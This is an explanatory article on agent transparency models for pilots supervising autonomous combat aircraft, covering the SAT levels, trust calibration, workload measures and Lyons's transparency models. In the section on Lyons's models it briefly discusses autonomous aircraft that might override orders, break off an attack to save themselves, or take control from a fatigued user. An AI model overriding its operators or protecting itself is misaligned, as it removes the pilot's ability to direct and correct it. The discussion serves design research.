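# Agent transparency models for pilots who supervise autonomous aircraft

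## What a pilot supervising autonomous aircraft has to judge

Under agent transparency models, an autonomous system should show its supervisor what it is doing, why, what is likely to happen next and how uncertain that forecast is. An agent here is software that pursues goals with some independence, for example by flying an uncrewed aircraft or recommending a plan. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the models in the 2010s as armed forces gave robots more kinds of work. In the best-known model, from the US Army Research Laboratory, transparency is how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*).

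These models now apply to fighter pilots too, because air forces have begun to fly agent-controlled aircraft alongside piloted ones and, in some test aircraft, to let an agent fly the plane the pilot is sitting in.

### The task

The pilot may sit in an aircraft that software flies, watching and ready to take back the controls. Or the pilot may fly a fighter and command uncrewed wingmen, autonomous combat aircraft that accompany it. The pilot names the task, and the wingman's software works out the route and manoeuvres.

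Suppose a pilot orders an autonomous wingman to search a sector to the east, and half a minute later it turns north. It may have detected a radar that the pilot has not seen, it may be short of fuel, or its software may have misinterpreted the order. The pilot must decide whether to let it continue, cancel the manoeuvre or send a new order, while also flying a fighter, watching other aircraft and answering the radio.

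Pilots have long trusted machines. In the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and two universities, ask why an autonomous wingman makes pilots uneasy when an autopilot does not. A pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, and can easily check the result. They suggest the same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone had replaced a trusted human wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and believe that help will come when needed.

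That contrast is an illustration, not a measured result. Lyons and colleagues also concede that, since machines are deterministic, the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". This concession may be more useful to display designers than the contrast. If pilots are uneasy because they cannot predict the machine, information about its reasons and plans could help. According to decades of earlier research cited in the review, automation tends to turn the person into a supervisor, and monitoring the technology often makes the work considerably more complex.

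### How far the programmes have got

The US Air Force wants 500 uncrewed wingmen, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, ready for combat by 2032, in a planned fleet of 1,000, and Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, directed one of Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft in flight. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the aircraft's own software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres or tasks, or given details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

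On 26 October, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range, according to Shield AI, whose Hivemind software controlled them. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that the company did not give the number of aircraft or the models.

Work is also under way on the other arrangement, in which the pilot is aboard the aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). Smith (2026) explains in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that a test pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The agency plans to test several agents in live flights,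 partly to prepare for pilots who command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has let its own AI agent control a Gripen E fighter in trials of beyond-visual-range combat, Singsit reported in November in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (2026). Airbus announced on 12 October that the U740 Valkyrie, its version of an American drone, had made its first European flight. The company aims to have the drone ready for combat with the German Air Force by 2029. Airbus says that nobody pilots the drone, that a Eurofighter pilot gives it tasks, and that if the task is to watch a sector, the drone calculates its own route and operates its own sensors (OKDIARIO, *Despega con cohete y tiene más de 5.000 km de alcance*, 2026).

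Germany left the larger European plan, a joint fighter project with France, in June 2026 and plans to decide what to do instead in early 2027. Cooperation on the "combat cloud", a network to connect aircraft and drones, is to continue, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*.

Most of this is news from the services and firms that run the programmes. It shows that software can take a broad order in flight and carry it out. How well a pilot can judge what the software then does has to be measured separately.

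### Awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the pilot's grasp of what is going on. Chen and colleagues took the concept from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements around you, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. A pilot who sees that a wingman has turned north has the first level. One who understands that the wingman is avoiding a radar has the second, and one who foresees that it will now reach the target two minutes late has the third.

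Endsley also devised the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as which aircraft has the least fuel and which will come within range first. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on what participants think of their own awareness. The drawbacks are that freezing interrupts the task and is impossible in real flight.

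The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easy to administer. After a task, participants rate the demand on their attention, the attention they supplied and their understanding of the situation. The usual score is understanding plus supply minus demand. Participants cannot mark themselves down for something they never noticed, and because demand is part of the formula, a change in workload can change the score even if understanding stays the same.

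Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original procedure, each person also weights the six scales by comparing them in pairs, but many researchers skip this step and take the plain average. Because people give the ratings after the event, they may not remember ten seconds of overload in an otherwise quiet half-hour.

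Two other methods measure workload during the task. Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with effort, but they also respond to light, which makes pupil size harder to interpret in a cockpit. A secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a lamp comes on, measures spare capacity. Slower presses mean the main task leaves less attention to spare. For transparency displays, eye tracking also measures how many seconds the pilot spends looking at the extra information and away from everything else. The measures can disagree, since a display may take up more of the pilot's viewing time without changing the ratings.

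### Trust, and the ways to get a decision wrong

An operator's trust in automation depends strongly on how reliable the automation is, and that trust affects whether the operator uses it. An agent's reliability can vary from place to place, so calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Chen and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed vehicle that marks threats accurately but tends to be unreliable in a certain terrain, and an operator ought to know both.

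An operator can trust a system too much or too little. Too much trust is associated with misuse, which means accepting the system's wrong advice. The operator may stop monitoring and overlook a problem because no alert came, or may follow the system despite signs that it is mistaken. Too little trust is associated with disuse, which means rejecting correct advice. In the account that Chen and colleagues adopt, the usual cause is a history of false alarms.

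A good display will sometimes lower trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expect the right information to improve the calibration of trust, which leads to better decisions about when to use the agent and, as a result, better performance. An experiment that finds only that people put more trust in an agent that gave them more information has not tested these effects.

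The Army report also has a table of the possible outcomes when an operator accepts or overrides an agent. The table uses terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice.

| The agent's advice | What the operator does | Kind of use | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Correct | Overrides it and adjusts wrongly | Disuse | Miss |
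| Wrong | Overrides it and adjusts correctly | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and adjusts wrongly | Error | None |

The fifth row covers a case that is easy to overlook, in which a pilot correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. An experimenter who records only whether the pilot accepted or rejected the plan will count this as a success.

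Chen and colleagues also include a column, omitted from the version above, that labels every hit as calibrated trust. But a pilot who accepts all the agent's advice will score a hit whenever the agent happens to be right, even though that pilot's trust is not calibrated. Calibration only appears over many decisions, including some about wrong advice.

Researchers measure both the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. From these rates they can calculate sensitivity, which is how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and response bias, which is how inclined the person is to agree whether or not the advice is correct.

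In a hypothetical case, an agent gives a pilot 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The pilot works through a comparable set with each of three displays.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| B | 59 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
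| C | 72 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where the false alarm rate is one minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into its distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For display A, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.50), or 1.28. Bias, written c, is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a negative c means that pilots lean towards acceptance.

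With display B, the pilot catches five more bad plans than with display A but also rejects thirteen more good ones. The pilot is more cautious but no better at telling good plans from bad. Only display C improves the pilot's judgement. Whether B is better than A depends on the consequences of each error. B is better if accepting a bad plan loses an aircraft and rejecting a good one loses only a few seconds.

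The overall score is a poor guide to any of this. The pilot decides correctly 82 times in 100 with display A and 74 times with display B, but a pilot who accepted every recommendation without looking would be right 80 times. Only 20 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, so a single decision changes the correct rejection rate by five percentage points but the hit rate by little more than one. A better agent gives wrong advice less often, which makes it harder to measure whether people catch its mistakes.

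Lyons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chien and co-workers in which compliance, the tendency to go along with an agent's suggestion, doubled when participants saw why a route planner recommended redirecting an uncrewed aircraft. The summary by Lyons and colleagues does not separate good redirections from bad ones, so the increase could mean that participants showed better judgement or that being given any reason makes people agree.

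### What more information costs

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, because the operator has more to read and process. They predicted that an agent could offset part of this increase by calculating the chances of success itself, so that the operator does not have to, and that a single integrated graphic might reduce workload further.

A few more seconds of reading hardly matter to someone planning a mission an hour ahead, but a pilot who has five seconds to stop a wingman's manoeuvre and needs four to read a panel has only one second left to think and act. The question is how much each layer of information (what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen as a result) helps a pilot tell good decisions from bad, and whether it still helps when reading takes time away from deciding. Most of the experiments tested students at desktop computers,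 and only a few tested pilots in simulators, so the answer depends a good deal on who took part and how long they had.

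## The Army's three-level model

Chen and colleagues published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, in April 2014. It sorts what an agent can show its supervisor into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, Level 2 covers why it is doing it, and Level 3 covers what it expects to happen. The six researchers, from the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, built the model from earlier theory and sketched displays for two projects then under way, a robot that accompanies an infantry squad and a planning system for an operator who supervises several uncrewed vehicles. They ran no experiment for the report, and neither project involved a supervisor who was also flying an aircraft.

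### The theories behind it

The idea of three levels comes from Endsley's account of situation awareness. Her levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, whereas the SAT levels describe what an agent shows about its task, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicts. A pilot may not look at this information even when all of it is on the screen, and a pilot who fully understands a wingman may still miss a missile from another direction.

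Chen and colleagues also drew on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) account of agents. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use these three terms for parts of a program. Beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be incomplete or out of date. Desires are its objectives and their priorities, and the objectives may conflict. Intentions are the course of action it has chosen. Their example is a system for managing arriving aircraft, then on trial at Sydney airport. It gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so its beliefs about the wind are incomplete. Its objectives might be to land one flight at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and make the most of the runway, and it may be unable to meet them all.

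In Rao and Georgeff's design, a program stores its chosen plan and reconsiders it only when something significant changes. Recalculating after every change would make it too slow to keep up with events, and never recalculating would leave it following an outdated plan. The designer chooses how readily the program gives up its plan. A "blindly-committed" agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the plan. A "single-minded" agent will drop the plan when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent will drop it when either its beliefs or its desires change. Three autonomous wingmen built to these designs could show a pilot identical displays until a new radar came on, and then act differently. Chen and colleagues include the agent's intentions in Level 1, but they do not list the conditions under which the agent would abandon them.

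Chen and colleagues took the trio of purpose, process and performance from the human-factors researcher John Lee. It goes back to his review with Katrina See, *Trust in automation* (2004). Lee and See argued that trust guides people's reliance on automation when the system is too complex, or events too unexpected, for a complete understanding. In Chen and colleagues' summary, purpose concerns whether the operator is using the system as its designer intended. Process concerns whether the algorithm suits the task. For example, the operator should know whether a vehicle only watches an area or also identifies the threats in it. Performance covers reliability, predictability and capability. In 2012, Lee proposed that displays show all three, and their history, in a simplified form that would not overwhelm the operator.

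These sources do not correspond exactly to the three levels. Chen and colleagues list purpose, process and current performance under Level 1, and the agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. In *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) place desires and intentions in Level 1 and beliefs in Level 2. A display that one experimenter labels L1+2 may contain something that another would include only in L1+2+3, so anyone comparing experiments has to check what each display showed.

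### What each level contains, and how to draw it

In slides for the talk *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) rephrases the levels as everyday questions. What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? Why is it doing that? What should the operator expect?

**Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions and progress. For a vehicle, the display is usually an overhead map with the route drawn on it. Chen and colleagues cite a convention from FLEX-IT, a prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles, in which a proposed route is a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. They also want values such as speed and fuel shown against their limits, as on a rev counter with a red zone.

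**Level 2** is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account, such as limited resources, risks and trade-offs between alternatives. Lines on a map can show a no-fly zone or impassable ground, but they are less useful for showing why the agent chose one vehicle over another. For that, Chen and colleagues borrow a design from Kilgore and Voshell, in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more solid if its equipment suits the task better. If the nearest vehicle has a large but faint icon, an operator can see at a glance that the agent passed it over because its equipment was less suitable.

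The same designers suggest showing fuel as a grid of squares that represents the vehicle's full capacity. Coloured blocks mark the fuel that each successive plan needs, grey blocks mark the reserve, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the vehicle below that line, the blocks beyond it turn red.

Their drawing for a lost radio link would suit a wingman, whose link an enemy may jam. A red X marks where contact ended, and a dashed line continues to the original destination. A new dashed line with an arrow shows where the software will take the vehicle in the meantime.

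Even a clearly stated reason leaves much of the reasoning hidden. Cha and colleagues give the example of a phone's navigation app that suggests another road because of a slowdown ahead. The driver learns the reason but not how the software weighed the options. Some interfaces show the weighing. In one by Shaikh and Goodrich, the user mixes "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" like paints on a palette, and the software plans a robot's path to match. Users found it the most appealing and the easiest of four designs, but the test measured preference, and a pilot with seconds to decide will not have time to mix goals this way.

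**Level 3** is the agent's projection, which covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in both. Chen and colleagues suggest a timeline that shows how long each vehicle needs for each part of a plan, and wide margins around a projected path where the vehicle may stray from it. A list of the factors behind the plan can use colour to show reliability, with a very old weather report in red. Cha and colleagues describe a display by Fuchs and colleagues for supervising drone swarms. A yellow line means the drone can reach a point but not return, and a red line means it cannot reach the point.

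Uncertainty is the hardest information to display, and Chen and colleagues concede that "the literature is anything but clear" about the best way to do it. People misread percentages, especially near the ends of the scale. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, and graphics instead of numbers when the operator has to judge relative uncertainty. They also advise designers to describe military outcomes in terms of success rather than failure, and to train users to read extreme values.

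Some evidence favours sparse displays. Chen and colleagues cite a study of automated air traffic control in which Bass and co-workers drew the likely spread of the data around each aircraft's speed and heading. This worked better than showing the system's probability estimate, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Cha and colleagues cite an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an icon stood for something hostile or friendly. Those who saw only a deliberately degraded icon did better than those who also saw a probability.

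The advice to speak of success needs some care, because wording alone could shift a pilot's response bias without making the pilot better at telling good plans from bad ones. According to the research behind the advice, people take more risks when a choice is presented as a loss and prefer the safer option when the same choice is presented as a gain.

Opacity also causes problems because designers have used it to mean different things. In Kilgore and Voshell's design, a faint icon represents a poorly equipped vehicle. In a later Army display that Cha and colleagues describe, a faint icon represents a vehicle whose capabilities or timing are uncertain, and size represents speed. A pilot who had learned the first design could look at the second and conclude that a vehicle cannot do a task when it only might not be able to.

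### When two levels may be enough

Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues say that transparency may not work this way, because their levels cover different aspects of the agent and an operator may not need all of them. They suggest that in a time-sensitive situation, the proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) may sufficiently inform the operator's decision. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later describes the levels as independent.

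The suggestion is plausible, because a pilot who only has to accept or reject a plan needs to know what it is and how it is likely to turn out, and reasons often take longer to read. But Chen and colleagues offer no experiment in support, and they do not say whether "time-sensitive" means five seconds or five minutes. The Army laboratory's later experiments did not settle the question either. According to Cha and colleagues, the experiments that varied the levels with a planning agent and a squad robot added them in order (L1, L1+2, L1+2+3), so no participant had Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2.

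Cha and colleagues would trim the display further by leaving out uncertainty, because they think marking it may not be very useful under severe time limits. The pilot would then see a forecast with no sign of how uncertain it is. Chen's slides include a warning, based on an Australian experiment, that Level 3 information may lead people to over-trust an unreliable agent. So the display that is quickest to read may also be the most likely to mislead pilots when the agent is wrong.

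### When trust should fall

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust in an unreliable agent. Much of the information that would lower it is in Level 3, which includes the agent's reliability, likelihood of error and past performance. A display that stops at Level 2 could give a plausible reason for a plan based on bad data.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues complicate this with evidence that showing an agent's uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable agent, because operators come to trust its ability to know its own limits. The two claims are compatible if people judge the plan and the agent separately. A pilot may doubt a particular plan because the wingman's software marks it as uncertain, and for the same reason trust the software more over a whole mission. A questionnaire that asks only how much the pilot trusts the agent will mix the two judgments, which makes it hard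 to interpret the finding in Chen's slides that operators' trust tends to rise with transparency. According to the slides, the agent's reliability may affect trust more than transparency does.

### Keeping the reading short

Much of Chen and colleagues' design advice aims to limit the extra workload they expected, mainly by using integrated graphics. They favour ecological interface design, which represents abstract quantities with features the eye takes in directly, such as line thickness or icon size. They criticise menus that disappear when the operator moves off them, because the operator then has to remember the figures.

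Integrating too much information into one symbol can make it hard to read. An icon by de Visser and colleagues combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust through its panels, colours and positions. A user would have to memorise many combinations, and two states could differ by only one small change.

Their other remedy, letting the agent calculate the chances of success, also removes a check. A pilot who only reads the agent's arrival time, without working one out in their head, probably will not notice if it is wrong.

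By 2021, Chen's slides summarized research based on the model as showing that performance improves as transparency increases, with no significant increase in workload. The slides also listed the effect on workload as a subject for future research. Cha and colleagues note that the researchers simplified the interfaces in their experiments with the planning agent and the squad robot because the participants came from universities. A full interface in a cockpit may well add workload even if a simplified one at a desk does not.

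### The 2018 extension

The original model describes information that passes one way, from agent to person. By 2018 the Army researchers expected agents that could learn from people and share tasks with them, so Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the model.

Their dynamic SAT model describes how the contents of the three levels affect one another while the agent works. They illustrate it with an imaginary vehicle that must visit a tree and a sign. When the vehicle chooses the tree, it projects that it will reach the tree but not the sign, and only the constraints on the way to the tree matter. An obstruction on the way changes the projection. Later the vehicle uses what it has learned to plan a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its state no longer matches its projection, so it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud, and the cycle starts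 again.

The same paper describes the levels as both independent and interrelated, and both can be true. A designer can leave Level 2 off the screen, but any change in the software's reasoning also affects its forecast. Once a wingman has replanned, anything the pilot read on the display a few seconds earlier may therefore be out of date.

In the model, transparency also runs both ways. The person has a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions, and can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the projection at any time. The agent in turn needs to know the person's goals and constraints, and it should display its understanding of the person's task so that the person can correct it. It should also show who is responsible for what, an idea from the Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons. The squad robot's display already showed the software's estimate of what the soldiers around it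 were doing.

In an abstract example from the Army papers, an agent has planned around constraints x, y and z, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that z is unimportant and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's reasoning on display, the operator might never have realised that z was making the plan worse. This is the papers' best argument for Level 2, because the reasoning lets the operator fix the plan as well as judge it.

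Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hope that such exchanges will also weaken the pull of a bad recommendation. They cite a 1997 study of flight planning in which 36 per cent of the participants who saw the software's poor suggestion before exploring for themselves chose it. But they left testing the two-way version to future studies. For the planning agent, they propose that operators click buttons or type into a chat box, which they admit would need either extensive training or software that processes natural language well. A pilot in a manoeuvring fighter cannot type, so the "plays" in the 2014 report are closer to what a pilot needs. These are templates for common manoeuvres that the operator can call up with a short command, often spoken, and then modify.

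### An invented example: a radar site and ten seconds

The following case and its figures are invented. A pilot is leading two uncrewed wingmen, A and B, ahead of a group of strike aircraft. An enemy radar switches on, and the pilot orders an attack on it. The agent proposes sending B. The pilot has about ten seconds to answer before B passes the point where it would have to turn.

The pilot knows that the strike aircraft will come within reach of the radar in three minutes. The pilot also heard on the radio a few minutes ago that another flight had destroyed a missile battery south-west of the radar. The agent has neither piece of information.

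| Level | What the display shows | Error it could expose | What the pilot must know to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dashed route for B that swings wide to the south and ends at a firing position near the radar; B's speed and fuel | The agent has picked the wrong radar | Which radar the order meant |
| 2 | A large but faint icon for A, which is closer but has no missile for attacking radars; a circle around the missile battery that B's route avoids, with the note "report 40 min old" | The detour avoids a battery that no longer exists | The news from the radio |
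| 3 | B in firing position in 4 to 5 minutes; a bar that shows success as likely, with a wide range; enough fuel to return | The attack will come too late | When the strike aircraft arrive |

With only Level 1 information, the plan looks reasonable because the target is right and the aircraft appears to be too. The pilot accepts the plan, and B arrives at least a minute late. Nothing on the screen would have prevented this misuse.

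With Levels 1 and 3, the combination that Chen and colleagues suggest for urgent decisions, the pilot compares four minutes with three and rejects the plan. But something still has to deal with the radar, and A is closer. A pilot who cannot see why the agent passed over A may well send it, even though it has nothing to fire.

With all three levels, the pilot sees that the battery is the reason for the detour and tells the agent to ignore the battery. The software draws a direct route that gets B there in two and a half minutes, and the pilot accepts it. This works only if the pilot can correct the agent quickly, for instance by touching the circle on the map.

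Now suppose the pilot needs two seconds to take in the route, two for the forecast and four for the reasons. The display without Level 2 leaves six seconds to decide and act. The full display leaves two, which may not be enough to remember the radio call, connect it with the circle and make the correction. If the pilot is still reading when the ten seconds are up, B flies past its turning point, and the pilot has done worse with more information. If the pilot can take in the reasons from the faint icon and the circle in one second, five are left. With so little time, whether Level 2 is worth having may depend on how the designer draws it.

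Level 2 can also keep a pilot from overriding a correct plan. If the battery were still there, B's detour would look pointless on a display without Level 2, and an impatient pilot might order the direct route and lose the aircraft.

Some errors would not show up at any of the three levels. If the radar is a decoy and neither the pilot nor the agent has any sign of it, the agent works out its route, reasons and forecast from the same false assumption. The three levels then agree with one another, and the display looks convincing.

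## The Air Force model, other frameworks and objections

The Army's levels cover what an agent shows about the current plan. In 2013, a year before the Army report, the Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons published a wider list. It also covers what users should know about a machine in general, and what information about them the machine should show it has. Lyons then worked at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

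Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argued that researchers had defined transparency too narrowly. Some meant an explanation of a robot's unexpected behaviour, and others meant a figure for its reliability or a description of the errors it tends to make. He ran no experiment himself but discussed one from 2003, in which Dzindolet and co-workers gave people an imperfect automated aid for spotting a target in wooded scenery. Trust wavered after the aid made errors, and it recovered faster when people learned why the aid had failed. Lyons counts this as better calibration, which is a generous reading, because a fast recovery is well calibrated only if the aid deserved the trust.

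### What the robot should convey

Lyons sorts the information into "models", by which he means things the user should understand. Four concern the robot and its surroundings.

The intentional model covers why the robot was built and the principles it follows when dealing with people. If a robot might override an order, its users should know when and why. For example, a pilot needs to know before take-off whether an autonomous wingman will break off an attack to save itself.

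The task model covers the steps of the job, the current goal, progress towards it and the robot's abilities in current conditions. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The user needs to know the robot's goal, because hovering makes sense if it is checking a victim for signs of life but suggests a fault if it should be returning to base. The robot should also warn that its sensors detect life less reliably in mountains, so that the user can send people instead.

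The analytical model is the way the robot reaches its decisions. A user who knows that it combines satellite images with ground sensors can take more control if an enemy compromises the sensors. The environmental model is the robot's picture of terrain, weather, threats and time limits. The user should learn when hostile fire forces the robot to fly higher, and that its sensors work less well there.

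Two more models concern the human. In the teamwork model, the robot conveys which tasks belong to it and which to the human, and how much autonomy it currently has. Lyons borrows a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A wingman might gather and analyse information on its own, then suggest a target and leave the choice to the pilot.

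In the human state model, the robot conveys what it has detected about the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. It might recommend more autonomy for itself while an overloaded user recovers, or even take control if fatigue made the user unsafe. Lyons does not discuss the risk that, in a fighter, software taking on more work from an overloaded pilot would change the division of labour just when the pilot is least likely to notice.

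### Training as well as displays

Lyons proposes delivering this information through training and displays. Training can explain the robot's purpose and its methods of analysis, and practice with the robot teaches users its tasks, its environment and its share of the work. Displays can show the details that change, but he warns that too much information or an unintuitive layout may confuse and frustrate the user.

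This matters for a pilot who has only ten seconds, because reading done before the flight takes no time during it. In the decoy radar case, a pilot who had learned in training that the wingman's sensors cannot tell decoys from real radars would at least have had reason for doubt.

Lyons also advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since people who know a system well might perceive and rely on it quite differently. Most experiments on the Army's levels have tested novices in brief sessions.

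### How the two models compare

The correspondence in this table is approximate.

| Lyons's model | Nearest SAT content | What the SAT levels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Level 1: purpose and current goal | Standing rules, such as when the aircraft may override an order |
| Task | Level 1: goals and progress; Level 3: reliability and likely errors | Little |
| Analysis | Level 2: reasons for this plan | How the software reaches decisions in general, apart from what "process" covers in Level 1 |
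| Environment | Level 2: constraints; Level 3: limits on performance | The agent's wider picture of its surroundings, where it does not affect the plan |
| Teamwork | None in 2014; the 2018 version adds responsibilities | How much autonomy the agent has at the moment |
| Human state | None in 2014; the 2018 version adds the person's goals and constraints | Workload, emotion and fatigue |

Lyons's model has no separate place for forecasts. Lyons wants the user to know the robot's reliability and progress, but does not ask the robot to predict a plan's outcome or give its odds of success. This is a serious gap for a pilot who must accept or reject a plan quickly, and forecasting is the main advantage of the Army's model. Lyons's model is stronger on the rules and roles that a pilot could learn in advance.

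### Observability, predictability and directability

In their work on "coactive design", published in 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues instead started by asking what people and robots need from each other when their work is interdependent. They identified three needs. Observability means each side can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them in planning its own. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

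*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, describes the observability and predictability of a system's behaviour as one of the most common ways to understand transparency. Directability, the ability to change what the system does, goes beyond this, because a pilot may understand a bad manoeuvre perfectly and still have no quick way to stop it. The Army's three levels, as published in 2014, do not cover how a pilot would stop one.

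Both displays and experience can help make a system predictable. In the slides *Trust Research in AFRL*, Lyons (2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots about a system that takes control to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots liked the chevrons on their display, which helped make the system predictable. Unwanted activations still annoyed them in the third year, but Lyons notes that the problem was understandable and predictable and that pilots "had directability". Lyons lists the system's performance and stories of the pilots it had saved as the main reasons for trust, so the slides do not show how much the chevrons contributed.

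### Endsley's distinction

In 2023 Endsley distinguished between transparency and explainability, both of which the SAT model puts on one screen. In her account, transparency lets people understand what an AI system is doing and is about to do, so it directly supports situation awareness. Explainability concerns the logic behind the system's past actions or recommendations, and it mainly builds the user's mental model, the lasting picture of how the system works.

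On this view, much of Level 2 may belong in briefings and debriefings. A pilot who has learned over many flights why a wingman makes wide detours needs only a glance at a circle on the map to recognise another such detour. But the pilot's mental model doesn't include the particular fact behind today's detour, such as a missile report that is 40 minutes old, so that fact still has to be on the display or within quick reach.

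### Objections to the levels

Researchers have put different information at what looks like the same transparency level. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, compared how five sets of experiments built up their displays. The table lists each set by lead researcher, with the contents of its displays.

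| Experiment | Lowest display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado: plans for uncrewed vehicles | Basic plan | Reasons | Uncertainty | None |
| Stowers: plans for uncrewed vehicles | Plan and reasons | Predicted success | Uncertainty | None |
| Selkowitz: a squad robot | Status, map and resources | Reasons | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Wright, 2015: routes for soldiers | Routes coloured by energy or time needed | Reasons | Predicted effect on total resources | None |
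| Wright, 2016: routes for a convoy | Recommended change | Reason, such as dense fog | Age of the report | None |

The fullest display therefore meant showing a forecast in one experiment, uncertainty in three and the age of a report in the last. In Wright's 2015 experiment even the lowest display included a kind of forecast, because its colours showed what each stretch of road would cost. Some of these experimenters did not use the SAT levels at all, so the model does not account for every difference. A defender of the model can also answer that the levels only classify information, and that the fault lies with readers who compare labels instead of contents. That is fair, but nobody can apply the finding that "Level 3 helped" to a cockpit without knowing what the display showed.

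The levels also came from general theories, not from a study of a particular task. Endsley herself developed a method for such studies, goal-directed task analysis, in which researchers ask experienced operators what their goals are, which decisions each goal requires and what they need to know for each decision. In the invented attack on the radar site, the pilot decided by comparing the wingman's arrival time with that of the strike aircraft. A designer who worked through the levels would display the wingman's arrival time and leave the pilot to do the subtraction, whereas one who started from the decision would display the gap between the two times.

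The reply is that a general model was never meant to replace this work. Bhaskara points out that Chen and colleagues themselves said the information an operator needs depends on the context. Designers can use the model as a checklist after a task analysis, to catch a kind of information the analysis missed. But the model cannot rank the items on the list, and a designer with ten seconds of a pilot's time needs that ranking most.

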